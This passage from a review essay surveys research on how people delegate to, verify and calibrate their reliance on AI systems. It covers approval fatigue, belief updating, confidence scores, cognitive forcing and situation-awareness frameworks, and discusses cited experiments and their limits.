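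The result depends on the user knowing, for each category, whether she or the agent does better. Greenwood and colleagues assume that she learns this from experience, but Fügener and colleagues' participants had trouble judging their own performance. Designing an agent around its users' delegation choices is therefore risky when those users choose badly. In this example, a user who mistakenly delegated type C purchases more than about 43% of the time would be better off with the more accurate agent.

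A designer can't easily find the best delegate either. One approach is to watch which cases people hand over, retrain the system on those, and repeat. Greenwood and colleagues prove that this can fail to reach the best design, although it often did quite well in their simulations. Their model shows what can happen when people delegate sensibly, but they had no human participants and so couldn't measure how often people do.

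### What people say they would delegate

Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan, who devised the four-level scale of delegation in *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, also asked people what they want to hand over to AI. They proposed that the answer depends on a person's motivation to do the task, the task's difficulty and risk, and the person's trust in the AI. Their respondents showed little desire for full automation and mostly wanted to stay in the lead.

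That survey predates AI agents that can book a flight or pay a bill. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each respondent considered nine tasks, each from a different area of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than health or professional ones. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money, and less when they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Privacy worries were not independently associated with how much automation they wanted.

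Wheeler and colleagues say that people often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or final authority. The written answers support the claim about involvement, since 66% asked for help or collaboration. But only 9% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did. The question was about how the AI should perform the task, so people may have taken a final check for granted or not thought of it.

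*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* used a more direct question and got a different result. 56 engineering students and other AI-literate participants inspected an AI's answers to questions about seven short videos. After each one, they said what they would do with a similar task in future. They chose to use the AI and check its output in 59% of cases, to reject its help in 29%, and to delegate fully in 12%. Even when they gave the AI the highest trust rating, they chose to check its output in 37 of 64 cases, so people can evidently trust an AI highly and still want to verify its work.

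People also care about the actions an agent takes to reach a result. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. Participants trusted the agent least when it emailed a professor, with an average rating of 3.10 out of 5, and their desire to approve the action first averaged 4.65. Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but did not produce the same reaction. The researchers suggest that people most want to approve an action beforehand when it is both irreversible and visible to others.

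Some students rated the result as successful but were still unhappy that the agent had acted without showing them first. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". The study had 20 students and a single email task, so it suggests only tentatively that a delegator may need to predict the agent's actions as well as whether the final result will be good.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

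People may not prefer what gives them the best results. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this in a bargaining game with 243 people in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, and they didn't know what the chips were worth to the others. Each group played three games, with the same language model in a different role each time. On each turn, players could use the model or ignore it.

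The table shows the role that players said they would choose for another game, and how each role changed the group's total gain, as a fraction of the maximum possible. Groups without AI had averaged 0.537 in an earlier experiment. Another 21% of players wanted no AI.

| Role of the AI | What it did | Preferred by | Change in group gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggested a move that the player could change | 44% | +0.006 |
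| Coach | Commented on the player's own draft | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | Made the move, with no veto | 19% | +0.084 |

According to the paper's summary, groups gained significantly only with the delegate. That gain was significant before correcting for the three roles tested (p = 0.033) but not after (p = 0.10). The preference for the adviser is much better established than the delegate's advantage.

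Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", in which people weaken the AI's good proposals by editing or ignoring them. Players edited 29% of the adviser's proposals, more often making the trade smaller than larger, and only 30.5% changed an offer after hearing from the coach. Yet completed trades that began with AI help were worth almost as much with the adviser (3.20) as with the delegate (3.29). The gap was larger for trades that players proposed by hand, which were worth 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games.

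A filter on the AI's proposals doesn't directly explain why people's own proposals were better. Zhu and colleagues think the delegates' offers improved the bargaining for everyone, but they acknowledge that good bargainers may have chosen to make their own proposals in those games. Time pressure also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds to make a proposal, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond, which left less time to consider the adviser's suggestion or the coach's comments.

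The paper treats the preference for the adviser mainly as a form of algorithm aversion, but there is a simpler explanation. The researchers deliberately didn't tell players that the model bargained better than people, so players had little basis for predicting how well a delegate would do. With an adviser, they could see each proposal first. That is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know how good the system is, even if it leads to a worse result.

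### Approval requests and long traces

When an agent carries out many steps, it is harder for the person delegating to predict how well it will do. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without error only about 60% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and nothing corrects them. A person who has watched it do single steps well could easily overestimate its reliability on the whole task.

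Developers often respond by having the agent stop and ask for permission, which turns parts of the delegated task back into advice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that this tires users, who have to judge the safety of each step while trying to get a job done. After many requests, most of them harmless, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

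Reading the agent's record of its work is a difficult alternative. The record can include the agent's written reasoning, plans, choice of tools, instructions to those tools and exchanges with other programs. An agent produces this faster than a person can read it, and even with the record, the user may not be able to tell why the agent changed its plan. People then take shortcuts. Mitchell and her co-authors cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

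They expect the problem to get worse with use. An overseer who only approves loses practice at the task and, through the out-of-the-loop problem, awareness of the situation. If developers train the next version of the agent on people's responses, poor oversight could carry over into the agent's behaviour.

This position paper reports no experiment of its own. Its evidence comes from earlier research on automation, studies of other AI tools and developers' accounts of their work. The argument is plausible and each part has some support, but the paper does not measure how quickly approval fatigue sets in or how many harmful actions people approve because of it. An experiment could measure both by varying the number of harmless requests before a harmful one.

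Lumbroso (2026) argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that a record of approvals is no evidence that the approver understood the agent's output, because a person can approve or reject output without understanding any of it. He proposes that agents record, for every important choice, the condition under which they would have chosen differently.

A coding agent that combines two conflicting versions of a file might report only that it kept the newer one, which is hard to assess. If it adds that the older version referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, a reader can predict that it would have kept the older version if the newer one had contained the outdated reference, and somebody can test this by changing the files. Lumbroso wants to score such records by whether a second reader can predict what the agent does when conditions change. His examples come mostly from his own projects,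 and he presents them as illustrations, so whether the records would improve oversight is untested.

### The forecast that researchers seldom ask for

Delegation depends more directly on the projection (forecasting) level of situation awareness than other uses of an AI system do. This is an interpretation, since the delegation experiments described here do not use Endsley's levels. A person taking advice can make up for a poor forecast by examining the system's output, which a delegator cannot do. Perceiving the case and comprehending how the system works help the delegator only if they improve the forecast.

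It is therefore surprising that these studies reveal so little about people's forecasts. Fügener and colleagues asked participants how certain they were of their own answers, but not whether the AI would get each image right. Zhu and colleagues asked players before the games about their general trust in AI and their confidence in their own bargaining. The students who used OpenClaw rated how well they had understood, before it acted, what it would do. These ratings measure the students' own impression of their forecasts, not how accurate the forecasts were. The participants who watched videos inspected an answer to the current task and then chose how to handle a similar one in future.

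The participants who guessed a model's apartment prices did make such forecasts, but they were taking advice, not delegating. Delegation is also a small part of the research. According to *Following Delegation Traces*, a survey by Gomez and colleagues found delegation in only a small fraction of the human-AI interactions it reviewed.

Researchers could easily collect the missing measurement by asking participants, before they decide whether to delegate each case, how likely the AI is to be right and how likely they are to be right themselves. Comparing both estimates with the results would show whether a bad decision came from misjudging the AI, misjudging oneself, or preferring to do the work despite judging both correctly. Fügener and colleagues' 74% could include all three kinds of mistake, which need different remedies.

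## How people adjust their reliance

As people use a system, their estimates of how likely it is to be right, and how likely they are to be right themselves, can change. They may learn from the system's successes and failures, compare it with themselves, or go by the confidence it displays. They may also decide that a case isn't worth thinking about and accept whatever the system proposes. One person could do all of this in a single shift, but each way of adjusting needs different information and can fail in a different way.

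### Learning from outcomes

Statisticians often use a Beta distribution to represent a belief about how often a system is right. Beta(8, 2) describes someone whose expectations match a record of eight right answers and two wrong ones. Its mean is 8/10, or 0.80. If the system then makes one error, the belief becomes Beta(8, 3), and the mean falls to 8/11, or 0.73.

A right answer would have raised the mean only to 9/11, or 0.82. After the error, it takes four right answers in a row to bring the mean back to 0.80. Someone who expects success learns more from a failure, so reacting more strongly to errors than to successes is not irrational in itself. Experience makes a belief harder to move, so if the belief had been Beta(80, 20), which also has a mean of 0.80, one error would have lowered the mean only to 0.79.

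*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people's updates with this standard. Its 240 participants did three tasks of ten questions each with a simulated AI, which was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel-planning questions and 90% of the questions about pictures. Before each question, participants said how likely the AI was to be right and how confident they were in themselves, then either answered or let the AI answer. Afterwards they saw the AI's answer and the correct one.

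Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but by only about half as much as Bayes' rule required (a ratio of 0.52). At that rate, the belief of 0.80 would fall to 0.76 after one error instead of 0.73. Someone who began the grammar task at Beta(8, 2) and saw seven errors in ten answers should then estimate the AI's accuracy at 55%, but would estimate it at about 67%, more than twice its real accuracy.

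The true shortfall may be smaller than the measured one. Biswas and colleagues estimated how strongly each person should react by asking what that person would believe after one right answer or one wrong one. People who exaggerated their likely reaction would then appear to react too weakly, and random noise in their predictions would also push the measured ratio below 1.

The finding that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err can be consistent with slow updating, because a small change in belief can be enough to change whether someone relies on themselves or the system. Someone who expects to be right 78% of the time should use a system they rate at 80% and stop using it if that rating falls to 76%. This can't explain why some people bet against a model they still thought was better.

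Beliefs also carried over between tasks. When participants ended one task with a belief 10 points higher, they began the next with one about 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since someone who doesn't know how an AI's abilities are connected could reasonably take poor grammar as some evidence of poor planning. The AI's accuracy on each task was also the same for every participant, so the experiment can't separate people's reactions to the task from their reactions to the AI's accuracy on it.

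People who expected more of the AI delegated more, and people who were more confident in themselves delegated less. The paper's coefficients imply that the odds of delegating were about 21% higher when belief in the AI was 10 points higher, and about 14% lower when self-confidence was 10 points higher.

Participants stated these beliefs before seeing the next question, so they were estimating an average. A radiologist who wants Clara's separate expectations for routine and unusual scans has to tally outcomes for each type. If one scan in five is unusual, collecting ten outcomes for unusual scans takes about 50 scans. The radiologist must also notice which distinction matters before starting the tally.

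### Comparing oneself with the system

People can misjudge themselves as well as the system. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied this with 249 online participants who answered logic questions. In one question, a physician cites the low number of prescriptions for ulcer medicine in his country as evidence that ulcers are rare there. Participants chose which of four further facts would most strengthen his argument, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer.

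The questions came in two batches of six, and the AI was right on four in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many they had got right with the AI's help. The table groups participants by how accurate their first estimate was.

| First batch | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched after first disagreeing with the AI | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
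| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

Gaole He and colleagues conclude that people who overrate their competence rely too little on AI. They connect this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task also lack the skill to notice that they are.

The result comes partly from how the study grouped people. Suppose two people both think they got four questions right. One follows the AI's good advice and gets four, while the other ignores it and gets two. Only the second person counts as overestimating, and ignoring the AI caused the low score. Overconfidence may well make people rely too little on AI, but the same pattern could appear if relying too little lowered people's scores and they failed to notice. The RSR figures are also rough, because each person saw only two wrong recommendations per batch.

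Between the batches, about half the participants took a tutorial with four more questions. It showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimate fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Their reliance changed as follows.

| Before → after the tutorial | Had underestimated their score | Had overestimated it |
|---|---|---|
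| Final accuracy | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
| RAIR | 0.68 → 0.45 | 0.24 → 0.36 |
| RSR | 0.72 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.52 |

The losses among the underestimators were statistically significant, but the gains among the overestimators did not meet the threshold He and colleagues set to account for testing several hypotheses. They suggest that the tutorial left some underestimators wrongly believing they were better than the AI.

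Chance could produce much of this pattern. People who scored unusually well on the first batch were more likely to count as underestimators, and their next score would tend to fall with or without a tutorial. Overestimators' scores would tend to rise for the same reason. Chance could also explain some of the improvement in self-estimates, since that analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. Comparing participants who had the tutorial with those who didn't is less affected by this problem, and that comparison showed no significant effect of the tutorial on reliance or accuracy in the second batch.

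It remains unclear whether correcting people's estimates of their own accuracy improves how they rely on AI recommendations. Someone who correctly believes they get four out of six questions right still needs metaknowledge to tell which four answers are right.

### Reading the system's confidence

A confidence score, unlike an average, applies to the case at hand. Scores are statistically calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that it is right on 80% of the cases it scores at 80%. Calibrated scores can still be useless. If the head-scan tool gave every scan a score of 88%, its average accuracy, its scores would be calibrated but, like Anna's expectations, wouldn't show which flags to doubt.

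Even when confidence scores vary, the radiologist has to compare each one with their own chance of being right. The tool may also be least confident on the scans that the radiologist finds hardest. The radiologist can then see from a low score that the flag may be wrong, but the score doesn't help them find the right answer. Bansal and colleagues' participants had the same problem when the AI showed evidence for both sides.

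People can learn to correct for misleading AI confidence scores under favourable conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 participants watch coloured dots for one second. Participants then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with a confidence score, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help. Participants did this 50 times, learned the outcome each time, and saw one of four kinds of score.

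| AI's confidence scores | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50%, higher when the AI was right | 62% | 86% |
| Too high overall | 55% | 87% |
| Too low overall | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, higher when the AI was wrong | 42% | 69% |

With practice, people did as well with scores that were too high or too low as with scores centred on 50%. Reversed scores were much harder. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants given reversed scores were still no more than 60% accurate, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

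Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula in which c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance of being right that the person infers from it:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much attention they pay to the score. At the start, the estimated averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so a typical person would treat a score of 50% as a 65% chance of being right and a score of 90% as an 89% chance.

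After each answer, b and w change in proportion to how far the outcome differed from v. Suppose the AI gives a score of 90% and is wrong, and the person has a learning rate of 0.18 for both. They will then treat a score of 90% as a 76% chance of being right and a score of 50% as a 61% chance. But they will treat a score of 10% as a 43% chance, up from 29%, because they now give less weight to the scores. One confident mistake can therefore make someone less suspicious of an answer that the AI marks as doubtful.

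The task in the experiment was easier than most oversight. Participants had only the scores to weigh, and these separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time. An overseer also has a case to examine, and the scores for right and wrong answers usually overlap more.

Results with real displays are weaker. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which showing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but did not on its own improve joint decisions. Its own experiment improved decisions by further adjusting a calibrated model using prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities when they make choices. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, confidence did not strongly predict when people switched answers, and its effect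 depended heavily on the quality of the explanation.

### Base rates and a tool that favoured dengue

A score can be accurate for the patients on whom engineers tested it and misleading for others. In their study of AI with unbalanced training data, von Felten and colleagues give the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, the chance that a woman with a positive result has it is

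(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 7%.

In a clinic where 10% of women had cancer, the same calculation would give 47%. A system calibrated in that clinic would greatly overstate the risk in ordinary screening. To notice this, an overseer would have to know how common the disease was in both places and account for the difference. Many people, including doctors, ignore how common a disease is, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

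Von Felten and colleagues tested reliance on advice rather than confidence scores in an experiment with colds, influenza and dengue fever. Each participant used two tools, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mainly on dengue cases. The researchers told participants that dengue was very rare in Europe, and chose the test cases so that each tool was right half the time.

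With the balanced tool, participants accepted 55% of the advice that would have corrected a mistake and gave up 42% of their right answers when the tool was wrong. With the tool trained mainly on dengue, they accepted 12% of the advice that would have corrected a mistake but gave up 25% of their right answers when the tool was wrong. The researchers think some people noticed this tool's bias and stopped relying on it even when it was right.

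Yet as participants worked through the cases, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the tool's advice. They seem to have grown suspicious of the tool but still picked up its bias toward dengue.

The researchers report that participants did not initially neglect the rarity of dengue. But before receiving advice from the balanced tool, participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. That is very often for a disease that, according to the study's instructions, had only six locally acquired cases in Europe.

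### Language models that sound certain

A language model also conveys confidence through its tone, which can be a poor guide to its accuracy. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models tend to write fluently and confidently and cannot reliably express uncertainty. A model may state an invented fact in the same tone as a true one, and readers may take polished writing as a sign of accuracy.

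Showing a model's certainty separately from its tone may have only a small effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who saw no explanation rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. They were nearly as confident when the advice was wrong (5.70) as when it was correct (5.86). Explaining the AI's uncertainty made no significant difference to overall confidence.

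### Deciding whether to think

All these adjustments take effort, and people may accept advice without making any of them if checking doesn't seem worth the effort. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether cognitive forcing could change this. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar.

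A simulated AI found the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, sometimes with the AI's stated confidence. In the forcing designs, they had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
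| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter when participants chose what to remove, but only from 30% to 26% for the complete swap, a drop that could be due to chance. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, and stating the AI's confidence made no significant difference either.

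With forcing, participants caught more of the AI's mistakes but seem to have lost some of the benefit of its good advice, which may be why overall accuracy did not improve. By a rough calculation from the averages, when the AI was right, they removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64 for the ordinary ones. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design by user ratings could therefore choose one that makes the AI's errors harder to catch.

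Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, but their figures are less clear. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who removed the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among these people and from 9% to 26% among the others. The groups' gains differed more for the complete swap, where success rose from 2% to 11% in the high-need group and from 3% to 6% in the other. Only the high-need group liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones.

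Later evidence on forcing is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research suggesting that forcing may even worsen automation bias. In their experiment, however, Srinivasan and Thomason reduced over-reliance with a ten-second wait that applied only to people whose trust was high.

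Over-reliance also depends on which question people are asked to think about. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task before deciding whether to accept its draft. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort, although participants found the question about changing a step more helpful. Combining the two questions may have been ineffective or even harmful.

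*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) also found that users underrated the support they received. The 297 participants wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, some had to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. This group wrote better first briefs, and also better second briefs, when the support was gone. But they rated the AI as less helpful and more mentally demanding. The experiment measured writing quality, so it does not show whether people caught more of the AI's errors.

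Making people think about every case takes time. A 30-second wait per scan would add 50 minutes to a list of 100. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only when it is likely to improve the decision. This requires predicting where the person or the AI will go wrong, and software that could do this well would already be doing much of the overseer's job.

### Late feedback, rare errors and updates

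Unlike the participants in the learning experiments, radiologists often get feedback late or not at all. A radiologist who overrides a correct flag for a bleed may never learn of the mistake if the bleed gets worse and the patient goes to another hospital.

In an experiment cited by *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Lu and Yin found that people who get little feedback on performance fall back on rules of thumb that can cause both over-reliance and under-reliance. For example, a radiologist who never learns the diagnosis can still see how often the tool agrees with them. If they judge the tool by that agreement, they will overrate one that makes the same mistakes they do and underrate one that catches what they miss. It is still unclear how much people change their reliance when a correction arrives long after the decision.

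People have little to learn from when a tool rarely makes errors. If a tool is wrong on 1% of scans, there is about a 37% chance that it will make no errors in 100 scans. Someone would have to see about 300 right answers in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. To find out what the errors have in common, they would need to see several errors, which would take many hundreds of scans. Participants in the experiments on learning had far more errors to learn from, because the AI was wrong on between 10% and 70% of questions.

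Software updates create the opposite problem, because they can make long experience out of date. Someone who has seen 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones expects a system to be right 80% of the time. If an update lowers its accuracy to 60%, seeing 100 more answers, 60 of them right, would lower that expectation only to 78% (860 of 1,100). Giving old evidence less weight would help, but would also make the person overreact to chance runs of wrong answers.

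An update can also leave a tool's average accuracy unchanged while fixing some errors and introducing others. A radiologist who had learned to doubt the tool's flags on calcium deposits might keep doubting them after engineers fixed the problem, and have no reason to suspect the new errors. It is not known how well people would adjust if somebody told them about the change.

### Months of use

There is little evidence on long-term use. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI more over time, although they knew it was imperfect. Trust also depended on the system's transparency and consistency and on the professionals' own values. The increase in trust may have been justified if the system was good, but it doesn't show that the professionals got better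 at spotting its errors.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that they saw AI as increasingly reliable. The waves had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and the survey measured people's opinions of AI rather than whether they relied on it at the right times.

Researchers know even less about long conversations with a chatbot. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that conversation gives people more evidence of an adviser's competence, but also gives the adviser more ways to persuade them. A follow-up question can expose a mistake or prompt the adviser to defend it convincingly.

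Long use of AI may also change a person's own skill. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance* cites research by Riedl and Bogert which found that whether chess players improved or stagnated depended on how they used AI feedback. Kewenig and colleagues cite a high-stakes workplace where early gains from AI hid a decline in experts' judgement that became visible only later. Experts who don't notice that their skill has declined will overestimate their own chance of being right, even if they have learned exactly how good the system is.

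## Does each literature match one level of awareness?

A person learning when to rely on a system can notice its errors, work out why it makes them, or anticipate the next one. These abilities correspond to perception, comprehension and projection, and at first glance each literature seems to match one of these levels. Algorithm aversion would concern perception, because people react to an error they have seen or to a label saying that advice came from an algorithm. Explainability would concern comprehension, because explanations give reasons. Trust and delegation would concern projection, because both depend on what a person expects the system to do.

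Researchers in the four traditions do not divide their work this way, so the mapping is an interpretation. If the mapping held, a hospital whose radiologists understood a tool but could not anticipate its mistakes would know to consult research on trust and delegation before paying for better explanations. The mapping is a good guide only if each tradition addresses only its own level, the higher levels depend on the lower ones, and a person who has all three levels of awareness relies on the system appropriately.

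### Explanations at every level

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, had already applied the three levels to AI, but they wanted explanations to support all three. In their framework, a level 1 explanation covers what the system did, level 2 covers why, and level 3 covers what it will do next or what would have to change for it to act differently. For the head-scan tool, level 1 could be the flag, level 2 the bright patch that triggered it, and level 3 how dim the patch would have to be for the tool not to flag the scan.

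They place most existing explanation methods, including heatmaps, at level 2, and they knew of no single system that provided all three levels. They also warn that knowing why a system made one decision may not be enough to predict its other decisions. For example, a skilled engineer might be able to work out a planetary rover's next moves from its goals and constraints, but the calculation may be too complex to do in time, so the system should also provide the prediction.

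Sanneman and Shah recommend deciding what to explain by listing each user's goals, the decisions those goals require and the information each decision needs. A researcher can then use a test like SAGAT to check whether the user has that information. The rover's engineer might have to say how much charge the battery has (perception), how much power the drive to the next site requires (comprehension), and whether the battery will last through the drive and the work there (projection). Sorting questions into these levels can be uncertain. The answer to the comprehension question is an amount rather than a reason, and the question could just as well count as projection.

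Sanneman and Shah propose the framework but do not test it experimentally. They leave later studies to determine whether such explanations improve awareness, and whether better awareness of the AI improves performance. They point out that researchers have mostly studied situation awareness in fast-changing settings, so the levels may be less useful for slower decisions. They cite earlier work in which more transparent displays improved comprehension and prediction, but RoboLeader's reasons for its route changes did not significantly improve comprehension.

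### Three tensions between people and AI

In *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction*, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used the levels to analyse three tensions they found in a review of 133 articles.

The first is between automation and human agency. As a system does more, people have less control over it and know less about what it is doing, though they may still have to step in when it fails. Jiang and colleagues suggest showing managers who supervise an automated logistics system its past and current decisions, the information behind them at a pace people can follow, and its likely next decisions.

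Another tension is between the system's uncertainty and the user's confidence. A program that plans work shifts may have no data on which workers get on badly or who has trouble at home. Jiang and colleagues propose that it list what its model leaves out. A manager could then look for the kind of fact that justifies an override, such as Meehl's broken leg.

A system's actual complexity is also in tension with how complex it seems to its user. While a self-driving car keeps to its lane, the driver needs to know only that it is working within its limits. If roadworks force a change of route, the driver needs a few details to choose another, but a full account of the car's sensors would get in the way.

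These designs are plausible, but Jiang and colleagues ran no experiment and mostly describe what they expect the designs to do. They also treat a loss of user confidence as a problem to solve. Trust researchers would first want to know how good the system is, because confidence in a bad shift planner should fall.

The tensions span the four traditions. The tension between automation and agency includes over-trust, opaque decisions and the loss of control that comes with delegation. Jiang and colleagues recommend addressing it with information at all three levels. Like Sanneman and Shah, they use the levels to organise what a person needs to know, which does not support the idea that each tradition belongs to one level.

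### Landing a probe on Mars

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested whether information about the situation helps people use an AI's recommendation. In two online studies of 90 novices each, participants decided ten times whether to land a probe on Mars. Each time, they looked at six charts of a proposed trajectory, made a provisional decision, saw the recommendation of an "AI Mission Computer" and then made a final decision.

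Some participants saw only the charts. Others first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the required entry angle, and some of them also had to answer questions about this information. The computer was always right in the first study and right 60% of the time in the second, where it failed in a particular kind of weather that participants had to discover themselves.

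When the computer was always right, people who had seen the conditions already agreed with its recommendation about 80–95% of the time before seeing it, compared with 60–85% for the others. Once everyone had seen it, agreement averaged about 90% in every group. When the computer was often wrong, the extra information had no significant effect on overall agreement, but it significantly reduced how often people ended up agreeing with wrong recommendations, though they still accepted roughly 40% of them.

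This is evidence that overseers reject more bad advice when they can see the situation for themselves. The role of awareness is less certain, because Srivastava and colleagues did not measure it directly. They used agreement with the computer before its recommendation as a rough measure of "shared situation awareness", and took 60% agreement as the ideal for the less accurate computer. But someone who agreed with that computer on six of the ten landings could have been right about all ten or only two, depending on which six.

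The participants who saw the conditions were also told, before they judged the trajectory, whether the computer had classified those conditions as risky. This classification was always correct, even in the second study, so it may have prompted some of the rejections. Srivastava and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot separate awareness of the situation from what participants had learned about the computer. They say in their summary that the method accurately calibrated trust. However, seeing the conditions had no significant effect on trust ratings.

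### Does each tradition stay at one level?

The table sorts each tradition's main measurements by level. The sorting is an interpretation. The last column contains behaviour, which belongs to none of the levels.

| Tradition | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm aversion | Whether people saw the model outperform them | Not tested, even after people saw graphs of how a model worked | Estimates of the model's future errors | Choosing the model, weight of advice |
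| Trust | How much operators monitored the automation | Seldom tested | Ratings of trust, mostly in the system as a whole | Using the automation or taking manual control |
| Explainability | Whether people caught a strange case, judged from their answers | Guesses of a model's output, ratings of understanding | The same guesses | Following right and wrong advice |
| Delegation | Little to test, because people usually do not see the output first | Seldom tested | Certainty about one's own answers, rarely a forecast of the AI's | Share of cases handed over |

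For explainability, people's guesses about a model's output appear in two columns. Researchers use them to test whether people understand the model, but Sanneman and Shah class them as a test of projection. Predicting the output is also different from predicting whether it will be right. The people who saw the apartment model's two weights were the best at guessing its prices but corrected its worst mistake less than others did.

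Algorithm aversion also goes beyond perception. In the airline experiment, participants saw the model's errors, estimated how well it would do next and then chose whether to bet on it, so the experiment covered perception, projection and a decision. Trust depends on comprehension as well as expectation, since one of Lee and See's bases for trust is how the system works. Sanneman and Shah discuss trust separately from their three levels because a system may need to give users additional information to calibrate their trust. They want explanations to cover the system's purpose, process and performance.

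The delegation literature matches its level of awareness most closely, because a person who hands over a case can rely only on a forecast. But researchers seldom record that forecast.

The mapping therefore roughly describes what experimenters show people or ask of them. It doesn't describe well what researchers have learned about people's knowledge, because the main results in all four traditions come from the last column. Human factors researchers did measure the levels separately in the RoboLeader and Army aviator studies, but many of their questions were about the task and few about whether the system would be right.

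### Predicting a system without understanding it

Suppose a radiologist keeps a tally and finds that 40 of the tool's last 50 flags on scans with calcium deposits were false alarms. Even without knowing why, the radiologist can now expect about four in five such flags to be wrong. The participants who learned to correct an AI's misleading confidence scores did something similar, because they had only the scores and the outcomes to learn from. So projection does not require knowing how a system works, but it does require perception, because a radiologist who never notices the calcium cannot keep the tally.

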